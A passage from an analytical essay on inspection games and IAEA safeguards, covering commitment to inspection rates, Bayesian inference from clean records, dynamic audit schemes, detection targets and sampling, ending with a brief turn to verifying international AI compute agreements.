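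The running cost therefore matters more than the total cost. If staff had to examine every image, raising the running cost from 2 to 10, the inspector would want to switch the system off whenever the chance of violation was below 12.5%, and the low-gain type would again cheat sometimes. Installation also has to be visible and hard to reverse, because a camera that the inspector can secretly leave unplugged is no more binding than a promise to inspect.

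Neither a lottery nor a camera obliges the inspector to act on what it finds. The difficulty with Weissenberger's deterring design was that the inspector could inspect as promised and still ignore its alarms. The calculations here assume this problem is already solved, because the inspectee automatically loses 4 when a violation is detected.

### When it is better not to be bound

An inspector that commits to an announced inspection rate is guaranteed to do at least as well as in simultaneous play only if it knows the game when it commits. An inspector with a doubtful prior about its rival may not know the game, so the guarantee may not apply.

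Suppose the inspector binds itself to 20% because it believes the high-gain type has a probability of 10%, then learns that the true figure is 30%. If the treaty prevents it from changing the rate, its expected loss is 29.2. An inspector that had made no commitment would move to the simultaneous equilibrium for the new prior, with 75% detection and a 25% chance of violation, and its expected loss would be 25. Commitment is still better if the inspector can commit again at a new rate, since binding itself to 75% would reduce the expected loss to 15. This is a reason for the treaty to include a review date, or a rule that raises the rate when specified evidence appears. But every such clause gives back some discretion to the inspector, and the inspectee will wonder whether the inspector will also find reasons to lower the rate.

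Misjudging the gain has a similar effect. If the low-gain type's true gain is 1.1, it cheats against a fixed 20% inspection rate, and the inspector again loses 29.2. An inspector without commitment that sees many inspectees can correct the error without knowing its cause, by inspecting more whenever violations rise above 25%. A tram company can find the right number of checks this way, because it has thousands of passengers a day and a mistake costs it a few fares. An inspector that watches one State for signs of one bomb has to set the right rate from the start.

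*Commitment versus Flexibility* questions a different assumption in the theory, that only the enforcer can move first. Avenhaus and colleagues had dismissed the possibility of an offender moving first because, they argued, nobody can credibly commit to an illegal act. *Commitment versus Flexibility* counters that when an offender's act is observable and irreversible, the enforcer has to choose its response afterwards. A State that openly builds a forbidden plant has moved first in this sense. An announced inspection rate is useless against it because there is nothing left to detect, and the inspector's side then has to decide whether the penalty is still worth imposing.

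## What does a clean inspection record reveal about the rival?

Whether years without a violation justify trusting a rival more and inspecting it less depends on what a hostile rival would have done under the same inspections. If a hostile rival would have cheated and probably been caught, the clean record is evidence that this rival is not hostile. If a hostile rival would have complied, the inspector has learned nothing about whether this one is hostile.

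### Five clean years

Suppose the inspector starts with a 30% probability that the rival is hostile, meaning that it would violate if nobody inspected, and a 70% probability that it has nothing to gain. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weights each possibility by how likely it was to produce that evidence. If a hostile rival violates every year and inspectors detect each year's violation with probability p, it gets through n years undetected with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Without false alarms, a rival with nothing to gain always has a clean record. If h is the prior probability that the rival is hostile, the probability after n clean years is

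h(1 − p)ⁿ / [h(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − h].

With a 10% chance of detection a year, a hostile rival has a 59% chance of going five years undetected. A clean five-year record therefore lowers the probability that the rival is hostile from 30% to 0.177/0.877, or about 20%. If inspection is strong enough to deter cheating, a hostile rival is also certain to have a clean record, so the probability stays at 30% however long the record is.

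For a hostile type that gains 12 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, the required detection probability is 75%, which gives the following results:

| Annual detection probability | Hostile type's behavior | Chance that it has five clean years | Probability of hostile type after five clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Violates | 100% | 30% |
| 10% | Violates | 59% | 20% |
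| 20% | Violates | 33% | 12% |
| 50% | Violates | 3% | 1.3% |
| 74% | Violates | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 75% or more | Complies | 100% | 30% |

A clean record reveals the most about the rival when the probability of detection is just below the level that deters cheating, and it reveals nothing above that level. This is no reason to aim for a 74% chance of detection, because the inspector would learn the rival's type only by letting a hostile rival cheat.

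The calculation overstates what weak inspection can reveal because it assumes that each year gives inspectors a fresh chance of detection. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hostile rival works at a secret site that inspectors never visit. Five clean years then lower the probability that the rival is hostile only to 25%, and no number of clean years can bring it below about 18%. Iraq had this problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large covert weapons program there, some of it close to facilities the IAEA had been inspecting.

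False alarms also make a clean record weaker evidence, because even an innocent rival is then less likely to have one. If inspectors wrongly accuse an innocent rival in 5% of years, the 20% in the example rises to 25%.

The inspector also has to know p. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, argues that better technology and more resources will not help unless the IAEA develops standards to gauge the strength of its safeguards. Without such standards, it is also hard to judge how reassuring a clean record should be.

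### The type that inspections were holding back

With more than two types, a clean record can be reassuring about one and misleading about another. In the three-type example, a detection probability of 20% deters the low-gain type but not the high-gain type. Five clean years change the inspector's beliefs as follows:

| Type | Prior probability | After five clean years |
|---|---|---|
| No-gain | 70% | 75% |
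| Low-gain | 20% | 21.4% |
| High-gain | 10% | 3.5% |

The high-gain type has become much less likely, but the low-gain type has become slightly more likely, and it will cheat if inspections stop.

If the inspector stopped inspecting, the low-gain type would start to violate, raising the chance of violation to 25% and the inspector's expected loss from 7 to 25. An inspector that assumes the rival will go on behaving as before would put the chance of violation at only 3.5% and wrongly calculate that stopping inspections would halve its expected loss to 3.5.

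A longer record does not solve this. Even after enough clean years to practically rule out the high-gain type, the low-gain type still has a probability of 22%. Inspecting with a 20% detection probability costs 4 and prevents a loss of 100 from that type, so it is worthwhile if the type's probability is above 4%. No clean record gathered at that detection probability can bring the type's probability down to 4%.

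An inspector that chose 75% because it feared the high-gain type is in a similar position. Everyone complies at 75%, so it never gathers the evidence that might justify going down to 20%.

The inspector could lower the rate for a while as an experiment, but this would increase its expected loss. With only the low-gain and no-gain types still possible, a year at 19% instead of 20% raises the expected loss from 4 to 22.6, because the low-gain type violates and usually escapes detection. A patient rival that recognises the experiment can also comply until it ends.

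### When the rival can change

An inspector can have good reasons to inspect less besides a clean record. The government that wanted a bomb may have lost power, or the State may have dismantled the plant that would have made one. If a low-gain type has a 5% chance each year of losing interest for good, the probability that the rival is that type falls from 22% to below 4% in 34 years, whether or not anyone inspects. But a rival can also become more likely to cheat, and an inspector that has stopped inspecting may not notice.

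Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, model this problem. In their model, the hidden risk belongs to the environment, such as a tax loophole that comes and goes, but the same formula can describe one rival whose type changes. Let u be the annual rate at which a harmless rival turns hostile, v the rate at which a hostile one turns harmless, and m the rate at which inspectors would catch a hostile one. Between detections, the probability h of a hostile rival changes at the rate

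u(1 − h) − vh − h(1 − h)m.

The last term represents what the inspector learns from finding nothing. Because m depends on both the amount of monitoring and the rate of violations, the term is zero if nobody monitors or nobody violates. h then drifts towards its long-run average, u/(u + v).

If u is 3% and v is 7%, this average is 30%. With m at 10%, h never falls below about 16%, however long the record stays clean, because the rival may have changed recently. An inspector that stops inspecting when its estimate reaches 20% should raise that estimate to about 26% after ten years.

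Che and colleagues also study an inspector that monitors only when its current estimate of the risk justifies the immediate cost. They prove that in the long run it does no better than an inspector that ignores its data. It cuts back as soon as inspecting only just breaks even, so it never becomes confident enough to save money by skipping inspections that aren't worth their cost. It can do better than the inspector that ignores its data if information also arrives without monitoring, for example from whistleblowers.

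When violations are neither very rare nor very common, the inspector's best policy is to keep monitoring at a reduced rate, even when the immediate benefit does not cover the cost, to learn whether the risk has returned. This also partly solves the commitment problem, because would-be violators know the inspector wants this information, expect it to keep monitoring, and cheat less.

However, the extra deterrence disappears if the inspectees see the same detection data as the inspector. A tax authority can keep its data from individual taxpayers, but a State knows how often inspectors have visited it and what they found. The result is therefore less encouraging for arms control than for taxes.

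### Using the record as a reward

A record can also help an inspector that already knows the rival's payoffs and type, if the inspector can promise to treat the rival differently based on that record. A record does not help in every repeated game. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, for example, an inspector with a limited number of visits can use the same strategy, and do equally well, whether or not it learns of violations in the periods it did not inspect.

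*Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) studies an inspector that faces two parties and can inspect only one of them in each period. A party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses c from a detected one, with c less than 1. If c is 0.7, deterring a party that doesn't care about the future requires a detection probability of 1/1.7, or 59%. The inspector cannot inspect both parties with 59% probability in the same period, so it can deter only one of them if neither cares about the future.

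If the parties do care about the future, the inspector can reward compliance with fewer later inspections and threaten cheats with more. Landsberger and Meilijson proposed such a scheme for tax audits in 1982. Taxpayers who pass an audit move to a group that is rarely audited, where they cheat until the next audit catches them and sends them back. In 1984 Greenberg added a third group for persistent offenders, who are always audited from then on. If taxpayers are extremely patient, this threat can make violations as rare as the tax authority likes, even on a small budget. It works much less well when they are less patient.

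Solan and Zhao find the best scheme for two parties. It starts with a contest in which both parties hold the same number of tokens and each has a 50% chance of inspection. When inspectors find a party compliant, it gains tokens and the other party loses some. The party with more tokens then faces fewer inspections, but these still deter it because it has more to lose. Anyone caught cheating faces certain inspection in every later period, so nobody cheats during the contest.

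The contest ends when one party runs out of tokens. From then on, the loser faces a 59% chance of inspection in every period and always complies. The winner faces only a 41% chance. After its next inspection, it repeats a cycle of complying for a fixed number of periods and then getting one period without inspection, in which it cheats.

Solan and Zhao give an example in which c is 0.7 and each period counts 90% as much as the one before. The inspector's loss is the number of violations, weighted in this way:

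| Inspection scheme | Weighted number of violations |
|---|---|
| Always deter the same party and let the other cheat | 10 |
| Greenberg's three groups | 7.456 |
| Solan and Zhao's scheme | 0.36 |

A party deciding whether to cheat compares what happens if inspectors visit and find it compliant with what happens if they find a violation. If they do not visit, they treat it the same way whether or not it cheated, so rewarding it for that period would not deter cheating. This is why a party loses tokens when inspectors happen to visit the other one, even though that looks unfair.

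In the published version, *Dynamic monitoring under resource constraints* (2021), Solan and Zhao describe the contest as a tournament. The party that inspectors monitor more often wins, and then violates more in the long run. The party with more clean inspections on its record therefore cheats more later. The inspector knows this, and allows the winner a few violations as a reward for many periods of compliance, not because it has come to trust the winner.

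This may be a sensible bargain with two factories that pollute a river, but a treaty can hardly allow a state to build a nuclear weapon occasionally. The scheme also assumes that the payoffs are known and that the inspector can commit to its plan indefinitely. The threat of much heavier inspection after a detected violation is easier to apply to arms control than the reward. The reward may also lead a patient hostile type to comply for years to earn lighter inspections. An inspector that does not know the rival's type then cannot distinguish this clean record from that of a type with nothing to gain from cheating.

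Treating identical parties unequally can help even without rewards, as in Eeckhout and colleagues' example of brown-eyed and blue-eyed citizens. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), it can likewise be better to give one party the minimum inspections and the other all the rest.

The timing of inspections depends on whether the inspector mainly wants information or deterrence. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator that inspects a firm whose reputation depends on the results. If information is the main concern, inspections should follow a fixed timetable. The best policy that keeps the firm at full effort can also combine the two purposes. In the 2018 version, Varas and colleagues describe it as two lists, one of recently inspected firms and one of the rest, with random inspections only of firms on the second list.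 After a clean inspection, a firm therefore has a short break before it can be inspected again.

### What refusal reveals

To tell a rival deterred by inspections apart from one with nothing to gain by cheating, the inspector needs a test to which they respond differently even while both comply. In the three-type example, with the high-gain type practically ruled out, a perfect test would be worth up to 3.1 a year, because the inspector could stop inspecting 78% of rivals and save the inspection cost of 4 each time.

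Helfstein (2009), in *Cooperation, Signals, and Sanctions*, an article in the Nonproliferation Review, finds that an offer of more intrusive inspection works as such a test only when proliferation is likely and the punishment is moderate. The traditional argument is that an innocent State should accept the offer to prove its innocence, and a State with something to hide should refuse or obstruct. In Helfstein's model, States choose how much to cooperate with inspectors, and effective inspections require them to give up either secrecy or other opportunities. States that are building weapons behave differently from the rest only under those two conditions.

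An example with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose an innocent State loses 2 by cooperating fully, perhaps in commercial secrets, and a State with a weapons program loses 10. If the penalty for refusing is 5, the innocent State cooperates and the other refuses. Both refuse if the penalty is 1, and both cooperate if it is 15. The likelihood of proliferation matters because an inspector that thinks it unlikely may excuse a refusal, and an innocent State then has no reason to accept the loss of 2.

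Helfstein compares the model with historical cases, including Iraq, South Korea, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and South Africa, and concludes that they support it. The cases do show that states' responses to inspection vary more than the traditional argument predicts. But there are only a few of them, and they differ in their governments, neighbors and sanctions, so they cannot closely test the model's exact conditions.

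*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) explains how a State could refuse inspection without having built a bomb. In the model, a State secretly decides whether to build one, and if it does not, it can prove this by opening its facilities. Opening has a private cost. A high-cost State always refuses, because opening is worse for it than an attack. A low-cost State opens if the cost is below a threshold. An enemy with imperfect intelligence then decides whether to attack a State that has refused.

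In one of their examples, there is a 90% chance that the State is the high-cost type, and the enemy's intelligence is right 80% of the time. The low-cost type opens, so a State that refuses must be the high-cost type. But refusal reveals much less about whether the State has built a bomb, raising the probability only from 74% to 82%. If the intelligence then indicates that there is no bomb, the probability falls to 53%, which leaves the enemy indifferent between attacking and holding back. It then attacks 37.5% of the time, even when the State has built nothing and the intelligence is correct.

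Better intelligence helps, though it makes refusing inspection less informative. In this example, if intelligence were more than about 86% accurate, the enemy would never attack after a report of no bomb. But as intelligence approaches perfection, even the low-cost State stops opening its facilities, because the enemy will probably learn that the State is innocent anyway.

A State may also want to be attacked. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, distinguish a "Deterrer", which wants to avoid an attack, from a "Provocateur", which would welcome an attack if it had no bomb. An unjustified attack would win the Provocateur sympathy at home and abroad. If a Deterrer values peace enough, it opens its facilities and the Provocateur refuses. The enemy can then infer the State's motive from a refusal, but still has to guess whether the State has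 a bomb.

Jelnov and colleagues apply both explanations to Iraq. Saddam Hussein may have thought that revealing his weakness would undermine him at home and encourage Iran and Israel to attack, or he may have seen an advantage in being attacked without justification. Either motive could explain why he refused to cooperate fully with inspectors, but so could a hidden weapons program. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounts that his resistance strengthened American suspicions, which became part of the justification for the 2003 invasion and proved to be unfounded.

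North Korea is a better case for the traditional argument. In 1992, IAEA investigations revealed that its government was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park argue that people who cite North Korea's bomb as proof that the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed overlook the treaty's role in detection.

An inspector can make refusal more informative by reducing an innocent State's loss from inspection, for example by letting it cover commercial equipment unrelated to the treaty. In the invented example, if that loss falls from 2 to 1, any penalty for refusal between 1 and 10 leads the innocent State to accept inspection and the guilty State to refuse. Before the reduction, the penalty had to be between 2 and 10. Such protections would not have helped much with Iraq if Saddam's main fear was that inspectors would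 show the world he had no weapons.

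## How have nuclear inspectors chosen detection targets?

In the models so far, the inspector works out a detection probability from its beliefs about the rival's gains. The IAEA, which has had numerical detection targets since the late 1970s, started from the physics of weapons instead.

### From a treaty phrase to numbers

Under the model agreement for States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards aim at "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and at deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use. The agreement does not define how much material is significant or how soon is timely. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA left these questions to an advisory group of technical experts, which in 1977 proposed figures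 for the amount of material, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The group described these figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which a State might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors should detect the sudden diversion of that amount. It depends roughly on the conversion time, the time a State would need to turn the material into metal weapon components.

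| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
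| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the State has already built and tested every plant it needs and has the rest of the bomb ready. The IAEA originally made this worst-case assumption about every State's ability.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives targets for detection probability of 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). Inspectors generally use the higher levels for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. The glossary suggests a small false-alarm probability, such as 1%.

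### How many containers to measure

Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A State that wants 8 kg has to empty at least four of them. If inspectors measure n containers chosen at random, the glossary's formula for the number they need is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, D is the number the State must empty, and β is the chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors will accept. For a 90% detection probability, β is 0.1 and n is 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 43.8, so they measure 44.

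The formula is a good approximation. The chance that all four empty containers are among the 56 that inspectors don't measure is 56/100 × 55/99 × 54/98 × 53/97, or 9.4%, so the exact detection probability is 90.6%. Inspectors need to measure only 16 containers for a 50% chance of detection and six for a 20% chance.

This assumes that a measurement always exposes an empty container. If it does so only 80% of the time, measuring 44 containers gives a detection probability of 83%. The State could also take half a kilogram from each of 16 containers. Inspectors would then need to measure only 14 containers for a 90% chance of including at least one of these, but their instruments would have to detect that a quarter of the plutonium was missing. The IAEA therefore divides the sample between quick methods that detect large losses and precise methods that detect small ones.

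The result also depends heavily on the significant quantity. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. If 1 kg of plutonium were enough for a bomb, the State would have to tamper with only one container. Inspectors who measured 44 of the 100 containers would then have a 44% chance of including it, and they would have to measure 90 to have a 90% chance.

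Plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid are harder to check, because inspectors have to compare what went in with what came out, and measurement errors can hide a loss. Cochran estimates that the plutonium accounts of a pilot plant processing 80 tonnes of used fuel a year would be off by half to one significant quantity annually, and those of some commercial plants by ten times as much. If the standard error of a plant's annual balance were 8 kg, inspectors working with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect the loss of 8 kg only 9% of the time. To detect it 90% of the time, they would need a standard error of about 2.2 kg or less.

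### Gains, cost or convention?

The advisory group's four questions did not cover how much a State would gain from a bomb. The IAEA's glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and says only that this level should rise with the ability to detect violations.

The deterrence formula still shows which States each of the IAEA's three levels would deter. A detection probability of 20% deters a State whose gain from cheating is up to a quarter of the penalty, 50% deters one whose gain is up to the full penalty, and 90% deters one whose gain is up to nine times the penalty. An inspectorate that relies on the 20% level for deterrence is therefore assuming, at least implicitly, that the gain is small compared with the penalty.

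The higher targets for plutonium and highly enriched uranium partly fit the formula. A State that diverts plutonium metal may be days away from weapon components, so it gains more from that one act than a State that diverts low-enriched uranium. But a bomb is worth the same by either route, so a 20% target for low-enriched uranium makes sense only if the State also risks detection at later steps. For example, if inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting the diversion, a 50% chance of detecting the secret enrichment and a 50% chance of detecting the conversion to metal, and these chances are independent, they have an 80% chance of detecting at least one step.

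Cost plays a large part in what inspectors do. Cochran says that limited resources and resistance from member States keep inspections less frequent than the timeliness goals require. Roberts makes a similar point in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* and adds that the goals cover hundreds of facilities that pose very little risk. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 States in 2025, an average of about 16 per State, although States with large nuclear industries get far more than those with none.

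The targets therefore appear to come mainly from expert judgment that became convention, with the budget determining how closely inspectors keep to them. Cost alone would not explain a ceiling of 90%. In the store with 100 containers, raising the detection probability from 90% to 99% requires measuring 69 containers instead of 44. By the formula, this 57% increase in work would deter cheating that gains a State up to 99 times the penalty, instead of nine times. In practice the benefit would be much smaller, because a State facing such thorough checks at a declared store would look for another way to cheat.

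Outsiders also cannot easily tell what detection probability the IAEA achieves. According to a 2017 critique published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, the agency's annual safeguards report no longer showed how far inspectors had met the quantity and timeliness goals (FDD 2017).

The targets also stay the same when the penalty changes. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council for refusing inspectors access to sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The Council imposed a series of sanctions after a similar report in 2006. This time it is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any action. If a State's gain from cheating equals the full penalty,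 the chance of detection must be 50% to deter it. If the State thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the penalty will follow detection, and would otherwise lose nothing, the chance of detection must be 80%.

### Effort that varies by State

From the late 1980s, the IAEA based its checks on the Safeguards Criteria, which set out what inspectors should do, and how often, for each type of plant and material, regardless of the State. After inspectors discovered secret nuclear activities in some States in the 1990s, the agency began to look at each State's nuclear activities as a whole. In 2001, it introduced the first inspection plan tailored to a particular State.

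Under this state-level approach, analysts list the technically plausible ways a State could obtain material for a bomb. For example, a State could take uranium from a declared conversion plant, make it into targets at a secret site, irradiate them in a declared research reactor to produce plutonium, and then separate the plutonium. Inspectors then aim to detect each step.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a revised version of the method. Analysts estimate how long a State would need to complete each path. They use standard processing times for a model secret plant that experts from member States helped to define. Paths of two years or less are "near term", those of two to five years "medium term", and longer ones "long term". Each path gets a detection goal, which is higher for shorter paths and more sensitive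 materials. Each step on a path then gets a performance target, and the team for that State decides which inspections and analyses would meet it.

By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 States. All of them had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. They had also received a "broader conclusion", the agency's finding that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Many other States have plans based on earlier versions of the method.

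A path that requires years of building secret plants gives inspectors more chances to find them. If each three months of work carries an independent 15% chance of detection, a two-year project has a 73% chance of being detected and a five-year project has a 96% chance. Inspectors can therefore spend less per year on a long path and still reach the same overall probability of detection. However, a longer project does not raise that probability if the secret plant is somewhere inspectors would never look.

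It is also a reason to spend less on inspecting a long path, but not to accept a lower overall probability of detecting it. The deterrence formula justifies a lower detection goal only if the long path is worth less to the State, perhaps because it is expensive or the government might fall before finishing it. Otherwise, a State that wants a bomb and can wait will take whichever path is least likely to be detected.

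For secret sites, Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, expects the IAEA to express its targets as the frequency of certain analyses at headquarters and, where possible, of visits, rather than as probabilities. Converting these frequencies into a detection probability would also require knowing how likely an analyst is to notice a secret plant. In a research plan, the IAEA (2018) listed the ability to determine detection probabilities among its most important needs.

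### Do beliefs about intent count?

Officially they do not. The IAEA's 2014 document says that the analysis of paths involves no judgment about whether a State intends to pursue one. The agency may take six factors into account when it tailors its plans:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the State
- the State's nuclear industry and related technical abilities
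- the quality of the State's own system for keeping track of nuclear material
- whether the IAEA can use certain methods there, such as inspections at short notice
- how well the State cooperates
- the IAEA's experience of working there

The list does not include a hostile neighbor, an unreliable ally or a president who admires nuclear weapons, although any of these might affect the violation gain more than the number of reactors does.

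Some of the factors do depend on the State's past conduct, however. After a broader conclusion, inspectors may make fewer checks at certain declared plants. This resembles the mistake of trusting a rival because of a clean record. But a State must accept the additional protocol before it can receive the conclusion, and the protocol makes secret plants easier to find, which may make up for the fewer checks. The IAEA also reviews the conclusion every year.

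Governments are freer to consider motives when they negotiate a treaty. In a memo for a Stanton Foundation seminar, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that how much monitoring they agree on depends on what they believe about each other's incentives to cheat and how sure they are. If they are nearly certain that the incentives are high, or that they are low, she expects a treaty with little enforcement or no treaty at all. Uncertainty can lead to a compromise, and in some cases to extensive monitoring.

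### The dispute over equal treatment

At the IAEA's Board of Governors in September 2013, some member States questioned the state-level approach. The agency held six technical meetings with members over the following year, then issued the 2014 document in reply.

The critics worried mainly about discrimination. A State can check that inspectors are treating it like its neighbors if they follow the same rules wherever they find the same material, but it has to trust their judgment if they write a separate, internal plan for each State. A government with powerful enemies might fear that those enemies' suspicions or intelligence reports would shape the plan for its State. Objectivity was also an important part of the original idea of safeguards, and some States may have joined the treaty expecting it.

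Supporters reply that identical effort is not necessarily fair and can be wasteful. Used fuel is a more urgent concern in a State that could quickly extract the plutonium than in one that would first need years to build a plant. Ward also cites the IAEA's budget in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Safeguards Selection and Optimization*. Spending on verification rose from about $145 million in 2007 to $160 million in 2010, barely faster than inflation, while the agency's workload kept growing.

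The IAEA answered that the approach gives it no new rights, that the list of six factors is complete, and that the same procedures apply to all States with the same type of agreement. It also said it did not aim to shift effort from one group of States to another. That assurance addresses the critics' concern but is awkward for supporters, because moving effort to where it matters most is a large part of their case. The 2025 report words the point differently, saying that the method allows the agency to "differentiate between States without discrimination".

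Under the deterrence formula, if two States have identical reactors and face the same penalty, deterring the one with more to gain from a bomb requires a higher detection probability. Uniform rules would give both States the same target. The state-level approach would too, because it accounts for how hard a bomb would be to make but not for how badly the State wants one.

Leaving out motives is probably still the right choice for the IAEA. It depends on the consent of the States it inspects, and ranking them by motive would amount to accusing those at the top. The ranking might also be wrong, as American suspicions about Iraq were in 2003. But an inspectorate that will not distinguish between motives has to set its targets for the strongest motive it considers plausible and apply them to every State with the same technical abilities, which would be expensive.

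The IAEA does not seem to have based its detection targets on an estimate of what deterrence requires. It reports that under the revised method, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of the States covered, in keeping with the need to stay within existing resources. A reduction may be reasonable because these are States with a broader conclusion, but targets based on such an estimate would be unlikely to fit the existing budget so well.

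### Dividing effort among States

In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011), Avenhaus and Canty model the inspectorate and all the States it inspects as players in a single game and look for the conditions under which every State is deterred. They aim for a formal, quantified method, in keeping with the objectivity of the original treaty.

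As an invented example, suppose three States require detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% to be deterred, and each percentage point takes the same effort in every State. Deterring all three takes 160 points of effort if the inspector can treat them differently, but 270 if it must treat them alike. With only 150 points, the inspector can deter at most two States under either approach. Equal treatment uses all 150 points to do so, by giving each State 50%, while unequal treatment needs only 70.

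When States look alike, the best way to divide inspection effort among them depends on how the chance of detection rises with effort. Using a model of one inspector and two inspectees, Avenhaus and the Canadian game theorist Marc Kilgour found that the inspector should spread its effort over both if each additional unit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. If each unit adds more, the inspector should concentrate on one of them, chosen at random.

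Sampling has diminishing returns. Suppose two States each have a store like the one above, and inspectors can measure 44 containers in total. If they measure 22 in each store, each State faces a 64% chance of detection. If they toss a coin to choose one store and measure all 44 there, the chance is 90.6% for that State and zero for the other. A State that does not know the result of the toss therefore faces only a 45% chance.

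When inspectors search a large complex for a hidden workshop, later days may add more to the chance of detection than earlier ones. Suppose three days of searching has a 20% chance of success and six days has an 80% chance. An inspector with six days to search two complexes in different States should toss a coin and spend them all at one, which gives each State a 40% chance of detection. Dividing the days equally would give each a 20% chance. The States must not learn the result of the toss before deciding whether to cheat, unlike the drivers in Eastern Flanders, who were supposed to know where the radar controls were. Secrecy may be difficult if inspectors need visas, because applying for one could reveal which State they will visit.

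Ward's model divides a limited budget among inspection methods at an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant in one State. The inspector tries to limit the amount and quality of the material that the State could divert undetected. A computer program calculates the best mix of methods for the inspector and the best diversion strategy for the State. It can also estimate the highest price worth paying for a new instrument, although the costs in the model are invented. The model includes no penalty large enough to make the State comply, so it shows how to use a budget well but not how large the budget must be for deterrence.

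### Finding violations in time

A target for detection probability needs a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, introduces a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement has failed in its purpose. In its model, the inspector makes a fixed number of visits during a period such as a year, and the inspectee violates at most once. A visit can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and false alarms hurt both sides. The paper examines the conditions under which the visits deter a violation, including when the inspectee can learn from earlier visits.

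In a simplified case, the critical time is one month, inspectors can visit at the end of any month, and a visit always finds a violation from that month. Six visits a year at randomly chosen month-ends then give a 50% chance of detection, and a 90% target requires 11. If the critical time is three months, two visits a year are enough for 50%. More visits also mean more false alarms. If each visit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a State that complies has a 26% chance of at least one a year with six visits, and a 43% chance with 11.

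Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, contrast the critical-time approach with one they call "playing for time", in which the inspector tries to detect a violation as early as possible. They show how an inspectorate can reach its chosen expected detection time with either a few thorough visits or many less reliable ones. In the monthly example, the chance of detection is 50% with either six perfect visits or 12 visits that each find half of all violations.

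The IAEA's one-month timeliness goal is longer than its conversion time for plutonium metal, so inspectors can meet the goal with no chance of detecting a diversion before the weapon components are ready. Suppose they visit on the first of every month, and a State needs 10 days to make the components. If it starts on the second, it finishes well before the next visit. Visits at random moments, averaging one every 30 days, would raise the chance of detecting the diversion in time to 28%. Reaching 90% would take a check every four or five days on average, which is practical with cameras and electronic seals but hardly with human inspectors.

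Cochran raises the same mismatch and thinks the conversion time is realistic, since Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also says that even detection on the first day might be too late, because the IAEA's staff would have to report to the Board of Governors, the Board would have to report to the Security Council, and diplomats would need time to apply pressure. So for plutonium metal, the response window, which is how soon inspectors must find a violation for a response to cancel its advantage, may be zero.

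For such material, more frequent inspections can at best ensure that a State is penalized after it has the components for a bomb. If it values the bomb more than it fears the penalty, b is negative and no detection probability will deter it. A treaty that kept separated plutonium out of most States would do more than extra visits, because those States would first have to extract it from used fuel. By the IAEA's estimates, this would give inspectors and diplomats one to three months instead of about a week.

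## What detection probability would deter a breach of an AI compute agreement?

A State that diverted plutonium metal could finish its weapon components before anyone had time to respond. A government that secretly broke an agreement on AI would probably need months to do the research and train better models. Inspectors would therefore have longer to respond, though that may not always be true.

AI compute agreements would limit what countries do with compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to develop AI. Each country might declare its chips and let inspectors audit its data centers. Most writing on the subject is about whether inspectors could find a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of detection methods, leaves open what response would deter a violator.

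*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that problem for two rival countries that agree to pause developing more capable AI while continuing safety research. One country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. The model is partly a test of Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040.

### Four payoffs and a threshold

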